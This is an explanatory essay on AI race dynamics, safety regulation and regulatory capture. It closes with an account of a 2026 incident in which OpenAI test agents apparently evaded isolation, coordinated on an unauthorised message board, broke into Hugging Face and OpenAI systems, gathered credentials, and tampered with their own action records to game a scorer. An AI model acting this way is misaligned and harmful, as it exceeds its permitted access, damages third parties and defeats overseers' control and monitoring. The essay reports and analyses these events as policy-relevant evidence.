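Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, and this happens at

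s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole gap between the least and the most skilled team. The last column comes from a second formula, for teams that all know one another's skill.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Disaster if everybody knows everybody's skill |
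|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster generally becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge. A leading team that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to go that far. Extra teams make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and they become less likely to win as more teams join.

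These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that nobody can recover from its mistakes, and that no customer or regulator punishes a careless team. They also depend heavily on µ, the importance of skill. If µ is 2 instead of 1, two completely hostile teams that know nothing about each other's skill will take full precautions.

The result about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* is probably its least useful for policy, because the teams in its model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Real companies also watch and respond to each other, so *Racing to the Precipice*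 is a poor argument against giving outside evaluators access.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a matter of trust

A simpler example shows why people who accept the same logic can reach opposite conclusions. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or fast, and the numbers measure how good the result is for each company.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3 for each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
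| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 for each |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company certain that its rival would be careful would do better by going fast.

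Now suppose that a rushed win also endangers the winner, so that it is worth 2 instead of 4. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and only 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A should still go fast. The game is now a trust dilemma, with two stable outcomes: both companies are careful, or both go fast. Which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 3p to A on average, while going fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should be careful if p is more than one half.

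The first game turns into the second when the risk of disaster lowers the value of a rushed win from 4 to below 3. If a disaster counts as 0, the same as losing, this happens once the chance of disaster passes 25%. But most people would say that extinction is much worse than losing a race. If it counts as −8, a chance of just over 8% is enough, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above that.

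The dispute over how dangerous AI is therefore becomes partly a dispute over which game the developers are playing. Someone who thinks there is no danger at all would change the other numbers too, since two fast companies would give the world useful products sooner. On that view there is no dilemma, and the only worry is coming second.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion using a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the two countries are nearly level and neither thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing, both race. As their estimate of the harm rises, a mutual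 pause becomes stable, at first only if they trust each other and eventually even if they don't. In some cases, though, the leading country would pause while the other raced to overtake it, as opponents of a slowdown expect China to do.

Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement demanding a ban on superintelligence. But Fudenberg and Koh, who have no such affiliation, find a similar pattern for companies. Both companies race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and either can happen in between.

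All these models depend on how dangerous each side thinks AI is, and each side also has to guess what the other thinks. A Chinese official who reads that the American president calls the danger a hoax has little reason to expect American restraint, even if the official is worried himself.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but raised that player's own chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. In unplanned analyses, players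 were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that result was less robust.

This fits the story of the two companies cutting their tests. But in the experiment, the setback hit only the player who took the risk, so it can't show whether people would take fewer risks if those risks might kill everyone.

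### The argument from China

Trump argued for speed in a post that The Independent quotes: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson had made a similar point on CNN the day before, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". A group of House Democrats wanted him to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Sacks wrote that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement" in a post reproduced in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

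The stronger argument behind these remarks is that if superintelligence gave its owner overwhelming military power, a country that came second to an authoritarian government might never catch up. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the world would get the same dangerous technology a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. A country with a comfortable lead also has time to stop and test its systems, which a country that is behind will be reluctant to do.

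People who take the danger seriously can accept much of this. In a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example in which a government would reasonably race. The government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, that holding back carries a 20% risk that its rival will build it, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If it cares above all about its own survival, it will take the 10% risk.

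Advocates of restraint reply that if the assumptions behind the case for speed are right, a race would be extremely dangerous. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if its makers lost control of it. To give a decisive lead, the AI would have to improve very quickly, leaving engineers little time to work out how to control it. China would also have good reason to interfere before the Americans finished. It might steal the technology, which would erase the lead, or attack the data centres if it couldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the United States could lose the race or start a war, but that the worst outcome is that "AI itself wins the race".

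That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the winner would be safe, but a weak argument for one country to slow down alone, which Katzke and Futerman don't recommend. They want an agreement that each country can check. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained, but thinks they can gain that confidence without trusting each other. In the worked example, inspections would replace trust by raising p above one half. Experts told Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, that they doubted the two governments want such an agreement.

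### How close China is

The MIRI researchers put the gap between the leading American and Chinese companies at about six months in 2025. In May 2026, Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). He said this shortly after Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so he seems to have had a similar gap in mind. But his forecast covered only cyber skills, and he used it to argue against regulating American companies.

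Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agreed that summer that China was catching up, but denied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that excessive American regulation was the reason. He is probably right, since Washington had hardly any binding rules on frontier AI. Townhall columnist Jared Whitley blames American export controls, which he says drove Chinese companies to develop their own technology. If so, that is a reason to reconsider the controls, but they are different from safety rules for American companies.

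A six-month lead gives the United States some time for safety work, but far less than the years or decades that some researchers think they need. A lead this small is also risky, because in both *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to cut corners is greatest when competitors are close together.

China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. DeepSeek and its competitors developed under these rules, so regulation evidently doesn't have to ruin an AI industry. But the rules mostly control information and don't limit how capable a model may be, so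 they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept such a limit.

China's government may not even be racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. Some Chinese companies do have the ambition, though. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

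The AI industry did much to promote the idea in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 commission, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, that warned of China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The companies clearly stood to gain from that advice, which, as with the extinction warnings, is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

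### What companies did in 2026

Sacks disagrees with companies that say competition forces them to hurry. He wrote in September that if they think their unreleased models are too dangerous, they should "go ahead" and slow down, because OpenAI and Anthropic are the ones setting the pace. He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that the companies won't hold back, or at least not for long.

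Anthropic's behaviour in February fits the theory well. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The company explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

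A company may want to drop a costly promise for ordinary commercial reasons, and competition gives it a respectable excuse. Coxon, who left because he feared competitive pressure, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor.

Later in the year both companies did pause some of their work, although nothing obliged a rival to do the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some training of its latest models, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused much more after an agent got around its restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet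 curbs* (2026). It then shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

These pauses show that competition doesn't make restraint impossible, but most of them came after a company's own models had misbehaved in ways that could have seriously harmed the company. Sacks pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers want models they can rely on. He wrote that trading some power for predictability "is simply good business." If he is right, the companies paused mostly to protect themselves.

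In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk of a setback falls only on the developer that ignores safety, so a developer can have selfish reasons to be careful. It is less clear whether a company will give up part of its lead to reduce a risk that falls on everybody.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model may be an example of restraint despite competition. In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, but by November Anthropic had slowed down without that help. Six weeks is a short time, though, and Google, which released four frontier models in about a month that autumn, showed little sign of following.

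In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. Gan thinks the White House accord could lower the risk by making companies take more precautions, but won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Sacks's suggestion that the companies agree among themselves might work better, but Amodei has noted that parts of such an agreement could be illegal without the government's support.

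### Power for the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the winner of the race keeps control of its AI and nobody dies, liberal democracy could still end in the winning country. The power that would let the United States dominate China would also let whoever controlled the AI dominate the United States. That controller might be a company, the head of a government project or part of the security services, and a successful coup would become much easier.

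Today, a leader who wants to overthrow a constitution needs soldiers and officials to obey him, and some may refuse. An AI that always did what its operator wanted would not refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that its operators could not override. Working out those principles would take years of public argument, and a secret race would not allow that.

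Nobody elected Altman or Amodei to hold such power. An elected government has a better claim, but only its own country's voters chose it, and they chose it for a limited term under a constitution. Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-directed project would move the power from the companies largely to the president and his officials.

Some ways of making the race safer would make this problem worse. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. Fewer teams would have less reason to skimp on safety, but fewer people would control the result. Keeping many companies in the race would spread power more widely but push each of them to go faster.

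In Gan's model, one way to slow the race is for every company to publish its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. He concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals. It would help terrorists and criminals as well.

The worry about a winner's power also assumes that somebody will win by a large margin. Katzke and Futerman say this would require AI to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. Sacks himself has pointed out that the leading models have stayed close together. If that continues, no company or government is likely to gain so much power over the rest, but Trump's slogan would also be wrong, because nobody would win AI in the way he means.

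## Whether regulation would strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain

A company can also gain power over its rivals if the government passes a law that hurts them more than it hurts the company. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it should restrain. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things that they can't, such as keeping new competitors out. A few large firms each gain a lot from such a rule, while each member of the public loses only a little, so the firms lobby for it and the public barely notices.

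Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that self-interested firms do better when they have moral allies. His example was American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor when the shops were shut. The two groups could support the same laws without ever meeting. In the AI version, worried researchers such as Hinton are the Baptists and a large AI company is the bootlegger. The comparison does not settle whether the researchers are right about the dangers of AI.

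If every AI company had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company taking in $5 billion, but 10% for a challenger taking in $50 million. Capture theory therefore predicts that large AI companies will ask for licences, expensive tests and limits on models that anyone can download, and that small companies will oppose all three.

Some requests for regulation do look as if they would strengthen the companies making them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most powerful models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Amodei wrote in June 2026 that frontier models should go through mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fail. Jared Whitley of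 Townhall thinks Amodei wants more regulation because he is better placed than any upstart to shape it, and that only the biggest companies could afford the bureaucracy. But a company's response when a legislature is about to pass a particular bill is better evidence than a speech or essay asking for regulation, which commits the company to little.

### What the companies did, law by law

| Measure | Main effect | AI developers | Others |
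|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safeguards against catastrophic harm, with state oversight | Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted it; Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments | Hinton and Bengio for; investors, startups and business groups against |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Companies publish safety plans and report incidents | Anthropic for; Meta mildly positive; OpenAI did not publicly oppose it | Advocacy groups for; critics warned that companies would leave the state |
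| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Similar to SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version | Industry groups lobbied against the stricter original |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Anthropic and OpenAI for | Passed the legislature by a wide margin |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Standards and a register for AI auditors | Anthropic and OpenAI for | AI safety groups for; trade associations opposed SB 813 or wanted changes |
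| Federal preemption (attempts since 2025) | One national law or ban overrides state laws | OpenAI asked for relief from state laws; Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on them | Technology investors for; the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |

SB 1047 is the best test of capture theory because it was the strictest bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The theory predicts that the largest companies would welcome such a law and startups would fight it. More than 130 startup founders did sign a letter against the bill with the incubator Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). But Google and Meta also sent letters opposing it, and Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI and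 that the bill created legal uncertainty (ThePrint).

Anthropic was the exception, though not an enthusiastic one. It first offered to support the bill if legislators made changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and most penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After they adopted many of its changes, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

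When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged people who had said the bill would give OpenAI and Big Tech a permanent monopoly to retract the claim. That seems fair, since companies usually know their own interests. Even if OpenAI was only holding out for a version it liked better, SB 1047 was not that version.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. This time he approached the AI companies directly, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). An early version required yearly independent audits, but the final law didn't. Wiener's office said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". This is a mild case of what Stigler described, since the law requires little change from a company that already publishes its safety plans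 and more from a rival that doesn't. A sensible safety law would do roughly the same, so we can infer little about the companies' motives from their support.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The legislature approved fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, but after heavy lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with fines of up to $3 million.

OpenAI's position has moved the most. It resisted SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 it backed audits in Illinois and endorsed California's auditor bills. In September it supported the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, but not the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). It still prefers lighter rules than Anthropic. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic has backed a Massachusetts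 bill that would require independent evaluation of the models themselves every four months, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

AI companies' positions on regulation have been mixed since 2025. They mostly resisted laws that would have let the state punish them for inadequate safeguards, and accepted laws that made them publish plans and submit to checks. The large companies also disagree with one another. In 2024, large and small companies were mostly on the same side, although capture theory predicted a split between them.

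A company can also sound keener on regulation in its own statements than in its lobbying. The Nation (2024) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cautions that members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group says, but their fees help pay for its lobbying. Californian legislative committees list the organisations that register support for or opposition to a bill. The lists for SB 813 from April 2025 and July 2026 both include TechNet among the opponents, and neither includes a frontier developer in its own name.

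### One federal law instead of fifty

Large parts of the AI industry want a single federal law that overrides state laws, an approach known as preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes preemption as the consistent aim of the industry's main super PACs, which say that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

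The complaint about fifty sets of rules has some merit. TechNet pointed to separate auditing proposals in Ohio and Connecticut that might conflict with California's. Such conflicts would hurt a small company more than Google, which can hire lawyers in every state, so federal preemption could make the market more competitive. But that depends on what the federal law contains. If Congress overrode state rules and put little in their place, the largest companies would escape rules that now apply to them, while most startups would gain much less because they are already exempt from many of those rules.

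People in this camp also use the capture argument, which holds that regulation entrenches incumbents. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the investors behind the super PAC Leading the Future believe this. One of the PAC's largest donors is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a leading incumbent. If he expected strict rules to protect OpenAI from competition, he would have little commercial reason to fund a campaign against them. He may expect those rules to cost OpenAI more than its rivals.

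The FRONTIER Act would replace some state laws with federal duties, including audits, so it is a more serious compromise than the ten-year ban, which offered nothing in exchange.

### Which companies the rules cover

The simplest protection against capture is to exempt small companies. Briefly's *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants* reports that SB 53 leaves out the vast majority of startups and adds duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion developing AI over the past three years.

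*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, accepts that these limits protect a "garage lab" but warns of a possible shortage of assessors. If only three firms were qualified and each appointment took nine months, the delay could keep a competitor out as effectively as a ban. That would matter most for a company just above the threshold, with less money than OpenAI to survive the wait. The bill's sponsors anticipated this problem and would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check each year whether there are enough assessors.

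Exemptions also leave gaps in a safety law. A revenue threshold exempts a well-funded company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence in early 2025, however capable its models are. A threshold based on computing power would cover such a company, but it would have to fall as developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. A lower threshold would then cover smaller companies.

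Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows how awkward this choice is. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, but that focus spared small developers.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models pose the hardest problem in designing regulation. Their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explains that many startups build their products on such models because they can't afford to train their own. Supporters of open-weight models also argue that more of a model's flaws will be found if more people look at it.

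A company that publishes its model's weights cannot ban a dangerous user or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the model private, and others may train the safeguards out of their copies. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would therefore be a moderate burden for OpenAI, but nobody who publishes weights could comply. Companies seeking an advantage and people worried about safety could most easily agree on a rule like this. Closed developers would lose a cheap competitor, and people who fear bioterrorism would be glad that nobody could download a model able to help with it.

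The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open development, objected that SB 1047 would penalise companies for opening up their models. The legislature partly addressed this objection with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. Many startups and investors still opposed the bill. However, Google and OpenAI were not its keenest supporters, which suggests that the closed developers did not want to use it against their open rivals.

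Lawmakers could treat open and closed models more evenly by requiring the same tests before release and leaving each developer to show how it would deal with any danger the tests revealed. Developers of open models would still find this harder because they must anticipate what other people will do with the weights, but that difficulty comes from the technology rather than from a rule written to favour their rivals.

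### Who chooses and pays the auditor

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up state-approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a company to get an audit, but that an audit can help a company sued over harm its AI caused. Gizmodo's headline, *Newsom signs AI industry-approved AI regulation bills into law in California*, stresses that the industry approved of both bills. The worry is that companies that choose and pay their own examiners will get lenient ones.

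Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, shares some of this worry. She told Jefferson Public Radio (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

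SB 813 was much more generous to the industry when it was introduced in 2025. It would have given almost complete immunity from injury and property damage claims to anyone whose AI a private body had certified. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies and thought only a handful of others would qualify. The committee's analysis warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

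The bill is a less clear case of capture than it appears. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because it kept the industry out of the certifying bodies. Consumer lawyers opposed it because it took away victims' right to sue. The bill became less favourable to AI companies as it went through the legislature. Legislators removed the immunity from lawsuits, and by July 2026 the draft only let courts treat an audit as relevant evidence.

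The sponsors reply that the companies would examine themselves without outside auditors. Bauer-Kahan said that the public can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says evaluators who understand the technology will hold companies accountable. Under AB 1405, auditors can't take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and they can't review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited system at the company within the past 12 months.

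Milad Pira, an academic at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO in *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* that an auditor's independence depends on whether it can tell the truth "without consequences", not on who pays it. He is right in principle, but these rules don't prevent a company from punishing an honest auditor by withholding next year's contract. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic supports this even though pooling would make its own auditors harder to influence, and that support counts a little against the idea that the company wants regulation only for commercial reasons. Pooling would work even better if someone other than the audited company also chose the auditor.

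Illinois has the opposite problem to California's, in that it requires audits but leaves open who is qualified to do them. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says that accounting firms can check a company against a written plan and hire technical experts, but will find it difficult to turn that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards. Specialist laboratories already have the expertise, but many do research with the companies they would audit, and the law forbids auditors to share a financial interest with the developer. The audits also mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company could pass by writing an undemanding one. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors of the largest developers would have to judge whether the plan was good enough.

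Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, which would prevent companies from choosing their examiners. But officials may hope for well-paid jobs at the companies they regulate, and the industry would have only one agency to influence.

### A regulator for the whole world

Some people worry about capture, where a regulator becomes too close to the companies, but many opponents of a global regulator fear that nobody could control it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. The investor Peter Thiel has suggested that a future world tyrant, whom he calls the Antichrist, could take power by talking constantly about existential risk.

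The economist Bryan Caplan made the argument more carefully in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Past dictatorships had free countries outside them, so their subjects could compare their lives with those of people elsewhere and sometimes flee. A totalitarian world government would have no free countries outside it, so it might last far longer. If it were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost control of its future.

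However, that argument concerns a world government, and an agency that inspects data centres would be far more limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked for decades without governing anyone, and it has no army or police. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. An AI agency might need to know more about people's private lives, though, particularly if it had to check how they used their models. Agencies also tend to ask for more powers once they exist.

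A treaty can limit this danger in several ways. It can define exactly which chips and training runs the agency may inspect, so that the agency can't extend its own powers. It can also separate the inspectors from those who decide on punishment, let courts review their decisions, or expire unless governments renew it. MIRI's draft lets members leave and requires the council's consent to inspect a suspected secret site, though both safeguards would also help a state that wanted to cheat.

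A few powerful states could also come to control a global regulator. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century, complaining that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China set limits for every other country while holding most of the world's AI chips. Adding members would partly address that complaint, but under the draft's consensus rule each new member could also block an inspection.

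## How the same evidence about danger is read differently

How much power a regulator should have depends partly on how dangerous AI is. People disagree about the danger even when they look at the same event. In 2026 they argued most about the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) a piece of software with a flaw. The agent passes if it uses the flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It used weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

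The agents managed to message one another and get online, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. In the days before that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a group of research machines.

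OpenAI then let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. They spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

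The agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret code for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got it, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer and find a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In July, however, most people thought the agents had been stealing answers. An expert quoted in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key.

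Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### Early loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, went further on her own blog, writing that, compared with earlier hacks, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). She meant a takeover that starts with agents gaining a hidden foothold inside an AI company and using it to influence the company's later models. This was her personal view, and nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to such a takeover.

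This reading best explains the behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they divided up the work and assigned jobs to one another. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Others abandoned their task and collected passwords and access that might be useful later, much as Bostrom predicted. Several noted that the attack was outside their instructions and carried on. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

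But it doesn't explain why the agents cared so little about their own survival. Some agreed to end their runs early so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

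Test conditions also matter. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal settings. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about a company that runs agents in huge numbers. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

### An ordinary security failure

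Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the loss-of-control story distracts from bad engineering. In an interview presented in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, argues that getting round restrictions and hacking into servers is what these systems are for. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that people had relaxed the normal controls and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected way to succeed.

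OpenAI's account supports much of this. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's observations were. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company thinks the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

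Newport wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He describes a single system that came up with a quirky plan, which leaves out the cooperation among hundreds of agents. He is right that OpenAI told the models to hack, but it told them to hack the software in the test, and some of the agents recognised the difference.

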